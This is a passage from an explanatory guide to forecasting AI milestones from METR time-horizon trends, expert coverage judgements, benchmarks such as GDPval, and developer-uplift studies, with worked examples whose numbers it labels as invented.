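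### Which years to fit

METR's original fit covered 2019 to 2025 and gave a doubling time of 196 days. METR found faster growth since 2024, with a doubling time of 109 days on the original tasks and 89 days on the expanded suite. The table extends each rate for two years from a horizon of 12 hours, counting 167 working hours to the month and 2,000 to the year.

| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after two years |
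|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original | 196 days | 3.6 times | 160 hours, or about a month |
| Since 2024, original | 109 days | 10 times | 1,250 hours, or over seven months |
| Since 2024, expanded | 89 days | 17 times | 3,500 hours, or nearly two years |

The fastest rate gives a horizon 22 times as long as the slowest, so the choice of period matters far more than the roughly 10% errors ErnestScribbler found.

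A trend line fitted to a long period uses more data, but it may average over a real change in the trend. Moss describes a visible bend around the time of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering. A line fitted to a short period reflects current conditions but is more sensitive to individual measurements. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a horizon rises from 15 minutes to 8 hours in two years. That is five doublings, one every 4.8 months. If the last measurement is twice the true value, there were only four doublings, and the doubling time is six months. The same error at the end of a seven-year record with 12 doublings would change the doubling time only from 7 months to 7.6.

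Recent rates can also change quickly. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. He judged progress to be somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate. Releases over the next few months made it look faster still.

The forecaster therefore needs a view on why growth sped up. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which an AI practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it became a large part, so the article expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Some newer evidence suggests otherwise. For example, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a METR estimate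 that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before.

An apparent acceleration may also be partly a one-off jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores on a capabilities index and found that the points also fit quite well with a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A forecaster who mistakes a jump for a change in slope will wrongly expect the extra gain to recur every year.

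### The shape of the curve

Moss fitted four kinds of curve to METR's data, and they described the past about equally well. The exponential has a constant doubling time. The quadratic and power-law curves both accelerated when fitted to the data, and the saturating curve levels off. Moss's central dates for two 50% time horizons, calculated in February 2026, were:

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
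|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The three rising curves reach a one-month horizon within ten months of each other. They reach a 125-year horizon, one guess at what an Automated Coder would need, within 31 months of each other. METR staff objected that some of the curves probably wouldn't fit the data going back to 2019. Moss refitted all four curves to the full data and still couldn't tell which fit best.

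In METR's tests on models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than either a constant number of extra hours per year or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But the first half of an S-curve looks exponential, and small changes in the data can move the estimate of its ceiling almost anywhere, so the lack of a slowdown so far doesn't show that none is coming.

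The main argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI able to do any task people can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. The argument gives no date for this change, which could come well after the milestone a forecaster cares about.

Another argument, from *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, compares an AI's success rate with that of people, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. If the AI's success rate falls more steeply with task length, the two curves cross at some length, which is the AI's horizon. As the AI's curve flattens towards the human one, the horizon grows without limit. The 444 billion minutes in the title are about 845,000 years, which isn't a realistic measure of what Claude could do. The trend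 in the slopes is noisy, as the article acknowledges, but it shows how a horizon could become infinite within a few years without any sudden change in the AI.

Some accelerating forecasts have already failed. *AI 2027* included a faster-than-exponential curve that reached an 80% horizon of about four hours at the end of 2025, according to a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of only a little over an hour. These results are strong evidence against that curve, but one that accelerates more slowly would fit the same data.

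A small calculation shows why a gentle bend is hard to detect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, the next doubling takes five months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it, the same time, or 10% more.

| Change per doubling | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less | 13.6 months | 33 months |
| None | 15 months | 50 months |
| 10% more | 16.6 months | 80 months |

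After three doublings, the cases differ by less than the noise in a single measurement, but after ten they are almost four years apart. In the first case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 50 months. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter of this kind, and Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time-horizon study, has said that changing it can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050. There is little data for setting the parameter, so a forecaster's choice of value is mostly opinion.

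### When models outgrow the tests

An AI's 50% horizon is easy to estimate when it passes most short tasks and fails most long ones. METR's 228-task suite has no tasks over 30 hours and only a few close to that length. Once an AI passes most of these longest tasks, it fails too few to show where its success rate drops to 50%. The logistic formula still gives an estimate, but that estimate depends increasingly on the assumed shape of the curve, and one lucky pass can change it by hours. The confidence interval widens most at its upper end, because the results can rule out a short horizon but not a very long one.

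This is called saturation. Forecasters should treat a saturated measurement as a minimum. If they enter "16 hours" for every model beyond the test's limit, the trend line will flatten even if models keep improving.

Longer tasks fix this, but METR has to write them and then either pay people for days of work to time them or rely on more guesses. New tasks can also change the slope of the trend, as they did when the recent doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should get harder for AI at the same rate as the present ones. Difficulty might rise little with length over some range above 30 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, and AIs would seem to progress quickly through that range.

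METR changed its suite again in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but AIs did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A single trend line may no longer describe both work that needs judgement and work that doesn't, so forecasters whose milestone includes a lot of judgement should be wary of a trend measured on coding tasks.

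METR can link an old task suite to a new one by running the same models on both and measuring how much their time horizons change. It did this for recent models in January 2026 but not for the oldest ones, so its fit back to 2019 still combines results from two suites.

### Backtesting

A backtest checks an extrapolation method against the past. The forecaster picks an earlier date, fits the line using only what people knew then, and predicts the later measurements. Repeating this from several dates shows how large the errors tend to be for forecasts of each length, and how often the true value fell inside the stated interval.

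In August 2025, GPT-5 had just scored a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and forecasters could choose between METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days and Greenblatt's 135 days for that year. Extrapolating at these rates gives horizons of about 4 hours 20 minutes and 5 hours 50 minutes for a model released six months later. Opus 4.6 came out at that time and scored about 12 hours.

Both predictions were too low by at least a factor of two. But the faster one still lies just inside the measurement's wide 95% interval, which begins at 5.3 hours. Opus 4.6's score was also the highest at the time, and the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. A fuller test would extrapolate a fitted line instead of starting from one model's score, and would compare the predictions with several later releases. Using METR's 109-day or 89-day rate here would be unfair, because those fits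 include models released after August 2025.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year, and by March her forecast already looked too low. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the best horizon in January was about five hours and that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours. Saturation would have made the forecast hard to score even in December, because METR's suite at the time could not have distinguished a horizon of 24 hours from one of 40.

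A more basic limit of backtests is that the record since 2019 has room for only three two-year forecasts that don't overlap. Three forecasts can expose a badly overconfident method, but they can't show whether its 80% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time. Trying many curves and keeping the one with the best backtest makes this worse, because with so few results, one curve will probably do well by chance.

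### The trend line in the worked example

The forecaster with the list of 500 office tasks uses the 80% time horizon because her milestone requires 80% reliability. All the numbers in this example are invented. She estimates that the current horizon, at the end of 2026, is 8 hours. A line through the last two years of data gives a doubling time of 5 months.

She then runs a backtest. At the end of 2024 the horizon was 17 minutes, and the doubling time estimated from data up to then was 7 months. Extrapolating from there would have given about 3 hours for today, less than half the true figure. A narrow interval around 7 months would have excluded the faster pace that followed, so she doesn't want a narrow interval around 5 months now.

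She judges how much each source of uncertainty alone could change the doubling time, choosing a factor that she is 80% sure the change won't exceed in either direction.

| Source | Multiply or divide by |
|---|---|
| Noise in the points | 1.11 |
| Fitting method | 1.11 |
| Choice of period | 1.29 |
| Shape of the curve | 1.21 |

She treats the four sources of error as independent, so she takes the natural logarithm of each factor, squares it, adds the squares and takes the square root. Multiplying the factors together would assume that all four errors go in the same direction. The result is 0.35, the logarithm of 1.42. Dividing and multiplying 5 months by 1.42 gives an 80% interval of 3.5 to 7.1 months. The upper end allows for a return to the old doubling time of seven months. She treats the doubling time as an average over the forecast period, so a curve that bends upwards counts as a short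 doubling time.

| Date | Doubling time 7.1 months | 5 months | 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| End of 2027 | 26 hours | 42 hours | 86 hours |
| End of 2028 | 83 hours | 220 hours | 930 hours |

The horizon in the fast case is about 3 times as long as in the slow case after one year, and 11 times as long after two. The table does not account for error in the starting figure of 8 hours. If the true horizon today is 4 hours, her central forecast would reach every higher level five months later.

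## Estimating how much of a range of work AI can do

Nobody can work out from a trend line alone how many of the 500 office tasks AI can already do. Testing every task would give the answer, but at 50 attempts per task, somebody would have to mark 25,000 pieces of work. A forecaster who can't afford that can ask people who know the work for a coverage judgement, then test a small part of the list to find out how far to trust their judgement.

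### A procedure for judging coverage

The forecaster should write the task list before looking at any AI results. Someone who has just read that AI drafts good contracts will think of contracts when she lists a lawyer's tasks, and may forget the hours spent reassuring clients. Job descriptions and official catalogues of occupations are a reasonable start, but they leave out much of what people do at work. Having a few workers keep a diary for a week or two also helps.

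Judges get careless by the 300th task, so they should assess a sample with the same mix of types and difficulties as the full list. Suppose a list is 70% short clerical tasks and 30% long analytical tasks, and AI can do 60% of the clerical tasks and 10% of the analytical ones. AI can then do 45% of the list. A sample with 90% clerical tasks would give an estimate of 55%, even if the judges assessed every task correctly.

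The judges also need a written standard for meeting the milestone, preferably with one example of work that just passes and one that just fails. Otherwise one judge may be thinking of a useful first draft while another is thinking of work that could be sent to a client without anyone reading it first.

Each judge should then answer alone, because if judges agree after a meeting, a forecaster can't tell whether they reached that view independently. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as its population density. When students could see one another's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group got no more accurate.

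A forecaster should ask for a low figure and a high figure as well as a best guess. People's ranges are usually too narrow, but Soll and Klayman found in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2004) that asking for the two ends separately makes them less so, perhaps because it makes people think of reasons for each.

Finally, she tests a random subsample, which has to include tasks the judges thought AI couldn't do. Otherwise she can only discover that they were too optimistic. If the judges say AI can do a share *y* of the tasks, a share *a* of those pass the test, and a share *b* of the others pass too, the corrected estimate is

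coverage = *y* × *a* + (1 − *y*) × *b*.

Good judges have an *a* near one and a *b* near zero. If *a* and *b* are about equal, the judgements carry almost no information.

### Structured elicitation

Statisticians have developed fuller protocols for getting numbers from experts. One of the best known is SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, by Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. A facilitator first gives the panel a summary of the evidence and a practice question. Each expert then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, a median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers, shows them all to the panel, and asks people to explain their differences. Finally, the panel agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to the discussion, which lets experts keep their private opinions.

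The discussion is useful for estimating coverage, where people often disagree because they are answering different questions. One accountant may say 70% and another 30% because only the second counted the time spent checking the AI's figures. Averaging their answers to 50% would hide this difference, which a short discussion would reveal. However, a senior or stubborn panellist can pull the group towards her own view, so a lot depends on the facilitator. There is little direct evidence that SHELF makes estimates more accurate. Most of the support comes from experiments on its parts, such as private first estimates.

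Roger Cooke's method, which he calls the classical model, tests experts instead of having them discuss their estimates. The experts answer questions whose answers the analyst knows and they don't, giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. Over 20 questions, a calibrated expert should have about one true value below her 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least as far from this pattern by chance. A second score is higher for narrower ranges. Her weight is the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration can get zero weight.

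This method has a better record. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reviewed 33 professional studies. Weighting experts by their scores beat equal weighting in 32 of them, but the same questions were used to set the weights and judge the result. When they tested the weights on held-out questions, weighting still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. The weighted estimates were much sharper than the equal-weight ones, though somewhat less well calibrated. Cooke was assessing his own method, which calls for some caution, but 26 out of 33 would be very unlikely by luck.

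Coverage suits Cooke's method unusually well because test questions are easy to create. The forecaster runs an AI on 15 or 20 tasks, keeps the results to herself, and asks each judge how many of 50 attempts met the standard. She couldn't do this for a question like "when will AGI arrive?", because no similar question has an answer yet. The test questions should come from every part of the task list, since a judge who knows what AI can do with a spreadsheet may not know how well it handles a lease.

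### Measured coverage

Some organisations have tested AI on broad samples of real work, and their results are a useful check on a panel's estimates. But the results differ widely. Two well-known tests came out within about a month of each other in autumn 2025. The best AI matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on one test and succeeded at one project in 40 on the other.

For OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and supplied the files needed to do them. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) from projects that freelancers had completed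 for pay. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, slides, spreadsheets | Video, 3D models, architecture, games, audio |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Best AI at launch | Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6% | Manus, 2.5% |

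The choice of work probably explains most of the gap. A language model can produce a report far more easily than an animated advertisement, and the freelance projects were about four times as long. Longer projects also have more parts that can go wrong. Many of the AI's submissions had missing pieces or files that wouldn't open, which is enough to lose a client even if the rest is good. GDPval also provides complete instructions, which removes the work of finding out what somebody wants.

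OpenAI's later models scored much higher on GDPval, reaching 71% in December 2025 and 83% in March 2026. The score is the share of comparisons in which the AI won or tied, averaged over tasks, so it doesn't measure coverage, the share of tasks the AI can do reliably. If the AI had an 83% chance of success on every task, its coverage at 80% reliability would be 100%. If it always succeeded at 15% of tasks and had a chance just under 80% on the rest, its score would be almost the same, but its coverage would be only 15%. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster needs results from repeated attempts at each task.

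Graders also add noise. Two experts who compared the same pair of GDPval outputs agreed only about 71% of the time. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators agreed about 94% of the time, probably because most of the AI's failures were obvious.

Lower standards give higher estimates of how much work AI can do. The "minimally sufficient" standard that Mertens and colleagues gave their workers is reasonable for an internal memo but not for a tax return. The 500 office tasks require the work of a competent employee, so that standard is somewhat too low for them, while GDPval's standard, the work of an experienced expert, is somewhat too high. The Remote Labor Index covers mostly different work, but it is a useful warning of how badly AI can do when nobody has tidied up the task beforehand.

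### Coverage inside AI companies

AI companies now publish coverage figures for their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It also includes measures of oversight and computing use.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a tree whose finest level has 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the automation on Epoch AI's zero-to-five scale. "Leads" is level four, at which the AI does most of a task from a high-level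 instruction and people only supervise. No category reached level five.

This coverage estimate is better than most because it used a large list drawn from records of actual work and defined its levels. But Claude was rating itself, and the records can't include work that left no trace, such as a lunch conversation that persuaded someone to drop a bad idea. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check the figures.

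A forecaster should also be wary of extending the six-month rise from under 1% to 26% in a straight line. More than 90% of the work was already at level three or above in August, and when many categories are just below a cut-off, a modest improvement can move many of them over it at once. If most of that work was already collaborative in the spring, the share at level three or above would have grown less sharply over the same summer.

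OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks that researchers had given them. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but more than half the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The classifier left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, so the results cover the work that is easiest to check.

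By November, OpenAI had success rates for different kinds of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, and 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. A single figure for "AI research" could fall almost anywhere between 25% and 79%, depending on the mix of tasks. Hypothetically, if half the work were checks and the rest were split evenly between the other two kinds, the agents' average success rate would be 57%. If half were inference coding and the rest were split evenly, the same agents would average 44%.

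### Felt and measured speedup

Many people find it easier to say how much faster AI makes them than what share of their work it can do, so they answer questions about uplift quickly, but they are bad at estimating it.

The classic evidence that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up is a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%. They thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

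The AI tools used in that trial are now out of date. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thinks these results understate the benefit, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one admitted avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too. Some developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded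 in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models do speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. Such trials are the best way to check people's impressions, which have meanwhile become more extreme.

The most extreme estimates come from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes informal Slack polls in which staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work. Reported speedups reached 12x in October. According to *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR had been harsher about an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, criticising the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing (METR, 2026).

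Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks readers to imagine a researcher who lives through ten days for each day that passes outside and does everything faster, including thinking and reading, but still finds a speedup of around ten times plausible. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Since labour is only one input to progress, doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company with faster researchers would also give them more computing power for experiments, which would account for much of the acceleration.

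The 26% figure is a rough check on the polls. Suppose the work Claude leads takes no human time, and the published shares correspond to shares of working time before AI. For staff to be 12 times as fast overall, they would have to do the other 74% about nine times as fast. That is a large speedup for work Claude doesn't lead, even though Claude may have improved between August and October. Correcting for an error the size of the one in 2025 doesn't resolve this, since dividing 12 by 1.5 still leaves an eightfold speedup overall.

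Other estimates are lower. Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates from this that researchers' uplift from coding agents is more than two if the code is as good as before and no more verbose, although some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, discussed an earlier claim of a fourfold gain and guessed that the true figure was about 1.55, or 1.75 for engineering alone.

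### What people would give up for AI

OpenAI asked its researchers a question that is harder to answer carelessly. According to Tadepalli, the survey in *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to the September article, asked what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount.

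Tadepalli converts these answers into speedups with a model of Greenblatt's, in which software progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour and *C* is computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers *s* times as fast, a team would be equally productive with AI and a fraction *f* less computing power when *s*^0.55 × (1 − *f*)^0.45 = 1. Solving for the speedup gives

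*s* = (1 − *f*)^(−0.45/0.55).

Giving up 30% of compute therefore implies a speedup of 1.34. For headcount, his figures fit a rule that a team's labour output grows with the square root of its size, because people duplicate effort and wait for each other. Losing 40% of the staff then corresponds to a speedup of 1/√0.6, or 1.29, which is close to the compute estimate.

The same formulas work in reverse. Tadepalli had used a sevenfold speedup in an earlier analysis of Anthropic, but dropped that figure after seeing what it implied.

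| Speedup from AI | Compute a team would give up to keep it | Staff it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 27% | 41% |
| 2 times | 57% | 75% |
| 7 times | 91% | 98% |
| 12 times | 95% | 99% |

Few research managers would dismiss 98 of every 100 colleagues to keep an AI model, and those who wouldn't don't believe that it gives a sevenfold speedup. The argument doesn't depend much on the exponents given to labour and compute. If they were equal, the sevenfold speedup would still make up for losing 86% of the compute.

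But the 1.3 is too low as an estimate of total uplift. OpenAI's researchers were comparing frontier AI with GPT-5.2, so their answers cover only the gain from about a year of progress. If GPT-5.2 had already doubled their speed (an invented figure), the total would be 2.6. The compute answer could also be too low if experiments are the bottleneck. A researcher might then refuse to give up any more compute even though AI had made her far faster at everything else, and the formula would then understate her speedup. The headcount answer avoids this, though people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues for reasons that have little to do with output. Tadepalli expects the true uplift at Anthropic to be above 1.3, but not by much.

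Somewhere between two and five seems more defensible to me than either end would be on its own terms.

The range is wide because the evidence comes from different companies, months and questions. Some of the variation arises because "faster" can mean two things. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about value, meaning what a worker's team or managers would find valuable. Someone who uses AI to make 20 charts in an hour may be 20 times as fast at making charts, but if she would otherwise have made two, and two were enough, the value of her work has hardly changed.

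### Common errors

People tend to judge AI by the tasks they remember. Tadepalli wrote a review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI, a fivefold speedup. He says he might have reported a fivefold gain if asked about his productivity, although the review was one burst of unusually suitable work. He also suspects that the wording of the polls encouraged high answers, since someone who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive". Going through a sampled list task by task is the best protection against relying on memorable cases, because dull tasks then get the same attention as striking ones.

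A demonstration is also weak evidence of reliability. An AI that succeeds at a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and the person demonstrating it will naturally show the successful attempt. Judges who have seen an AI do something once should ask how many tries it took and who, if anyone, fixed the result.

Tasks missing from a list inflate estimates of coverage by more than their number suggests, because they tend to be the ones AI does worst. Job descriptions seldom mention chasing a colleague for a missing receipt or noticing that a client is unhappy. If the missing tasks take up a fifth of a job's working hours and AI can do none of them, 50% coverage of the list is only 40% coverage of the job. Omissions don't affect a milestone defined by a fixed list, such as the 500 office tasks.

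Finally, two people can give the same percentage for different lists of tasks. An engineer who says AI can do 60% of the work may mean her own team's tickets, while an economist who says 60% may mean the work of every occupation in the country. Averaging these estimates, or plotting one as last year's figure and the other as this year's, gives a meaningless result because they cover different work.

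### Coverage in the worked example

The forecaster with the 500 office tasks draws a random sample of 100, keeping the full list's mix of accounting, law, software and administration, and its mix of short and long tasks. As before, all the numbers are invented. She recruits seven judges, four who do such work and three who test AI tools professionally. Working alone, they estimate coverage at between 35% and 70%. After a discussion, they judge that AI can do 50 of the 100 tasks to her standard. They also estimate that coverage was 35% a year ago.

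She then tests 20 of the tasks they marked and 20 of the others, with 50 attempts at each. She runs both today's best public model and the best one from the end of 2025, which is still available.

| The panel's judgement | Tasks tested | Today's model passes | Last year's model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do it | 20 | 14 | 9 |
| AI can't do it | 20 | 2 | 1 |

Half the sample is in each group, so the corrected estimate for today is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. For a year ago it is 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 5% = 25%. In four of the six tasks that the panel wrongly thought AI could do, the AI succeeded in 60–75% of attempts. The judges had probably seen it succeed and assumed it usually would. In the other two, the AI's work was good, but checking it took more work than doing the task by hand. After seeing these results, the panel adopts both corrected estimates.

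With so few tests, the 80% range for today's coverage is about 31% to 49%. Forty tests on randomly chosen tasks, with no panel, would have given an only slightly wider range, so the judges saved her about a dozen tests. They would have been more useful if the list had been too expensive to test or their judgements had been better.

The gain of 15 percentage points over the year has an 80% range of about 8 to 22 points. Using the same tasks for both models narrowed this range, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks raises or lowers both figures together. With a separate set of tasks for each year, the range would have been about 3 to 27 points, too wide to tell slow progress from very fast progress.

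## Putting both kinds of evidence on one time scale

A forecaster can turn her evidence into a date in two ways. On the threshold route, she decides what level of the trend line corresponds to the milestone, then works out when the line will reach it. On the coverage route, she instead extends coverage itself from its past values to find when it will reach the share of tasks that the milestone requires. Both routes involve a guess, because no AI has yet reached the threshold level and nobody has seen the upper part of the coverage curve.

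### Choosing a threshold

If a measurement doubles every *D* months, it reaches a threshold after

*D* × log₂(threshold / today's value)

months. The logarithm makes this fairly forgiving. With a doubling time of four months, a threshold ten times too high delays the forecast by 3.3 doublings, or 13 months. Unfortunately, people's guesses about time horizons differ by much more than a factor of ten.

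Kokotajlo's threshold for the Automated Coder (AC) illustrates how forecasters choose one in practice. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought AC would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Cutting the threshold to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new doubling time. His median for AC moved by roughly a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the shorter doubling time probably accounts for more of that change than the lower threshold does.

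There is a sensible argument for the cut. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, so if it was already more useful than Kokotajlo expected, an AI might not need a three-year horizon to replace engineers. But he had also shortened the doubling time partly because of the same model's test results, so he moved his date forward twice because of one model. And an impression of a model with a one-hour horizon is weak evidence about a model with a horizon 2,000 times as long.

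The threshold also can't be chosen separately from the shape of the curve. Going from a little over an hour to a year of work (2,000 hours) takes just under 11 doublings. At a constant four months each, starting from Opus 4.6's release in February 2026, they would finish in the autumn of 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. Most of the difference comes from his assumption that the doublings will get faster. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, he found that switching to a constant doubling time moved AC five years later, to 2034, and added that he might then have to change the threshold too. If horizons rise towards infinity as AI approaches human reliability, a 100-year horizon arrives soon after a one-year horizon, so it hardly matters which one AC requires, whereas a constant four-month doubling time puts them more than two years apart.

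### Uplift as the trend line

In the same update, Kokotajlo wrote that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate, if only someone had run a good study of it every six months. Nobody had. By August, though, the group had enough rough estimates to try, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made uplift their preferred method. Their simplest version has three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians for them were:

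| Input | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|
| Coding uplift in August 2026 | 2 times |
| Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | 5 months |
| Coding uplift at AC | 20 times |

An uplift of one means that AI makes no difference, so the model uses uplift minus one, which is the extra speed from AI. The extra speed is 1 today and 19 at AC, so it has to double log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 times. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months from August 2026, which gives May 2028.

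Lifland and colleagues prefer uplift partly because its threshold is less uncertain than the time horizon's. Their full model puts the uplift at AC at 32 times in the median case, which Kokotajlo lowered to 20 because the model leaves out the possibility that AI does some coding tasks less efficiently than people. Using 32 would push his forecast back by less than four months, whereas his guesses about the time horizon led to dates years apart.

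Most of the uncertainty is now about how large today's uplift is. The table gives the number of months to AC for different values of today's uplift, assuming that (uplift − 1) doubles every five months.

| Uplift today | If AC needs 20 times | If AC needs 40 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | 44 | 50 |
| 1.5 times | 26 | 31 |
| 2 times | 21 | 26 |
| 4 times | 13 | 19 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and 4 is the average from an April survey of Anthropic's staff. Doubling the threshold adds about five months, but switching between those two starting points changes the date by two and a half years.

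The doubling time is also uncertain. The speedup reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the extra speed went from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo adjusted this to about three and a half months because the latest model was ahead of the company's usual trend. He then settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. With a doubling time of three and a half months, AC would arrive in November 2027.

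Lifland and colleagues argue that employees' exaggeration wouldn't distort the doubling time unless the exaggeration was growing. This is true if people overstate the extra speed by a constant factor, because the factor cancels out, but not if they overstate the uplift itself. Dividing Anthropic's figures by 1.5, the overstatement in METR's 2025 trial, lowers the starting uplift from 1.25 to 0.83. AI would then have been slowing people down at the start, and the extra speed would have no doubling time because it began below zero.

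### Asking specialists how far a field has come

The coverage route is older than any of these trend lines. The economist Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, described a simple version in *AI Progress Estimate* in 2012. Back at a conference on probability in AI after a long absence, he estimated that in 20 years the field had covered 5–10% of the distance from where it had started to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans there roughly agreed. At that pace, the rest would take another 180 years if the field had covered 10%, or 380 years if it had covered 5%. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates of progress.

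Hanson kept asking specialists the same question until 2017. He wanted them to judge each field as people had defined it 20 years earlier, because someone looking back can always pick an area that has done well and call it the field. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers. Some of them are shown below, with the time left if progress continues in a straight line.

| Specialist | Field | Progress in 20 years | Years left |
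|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
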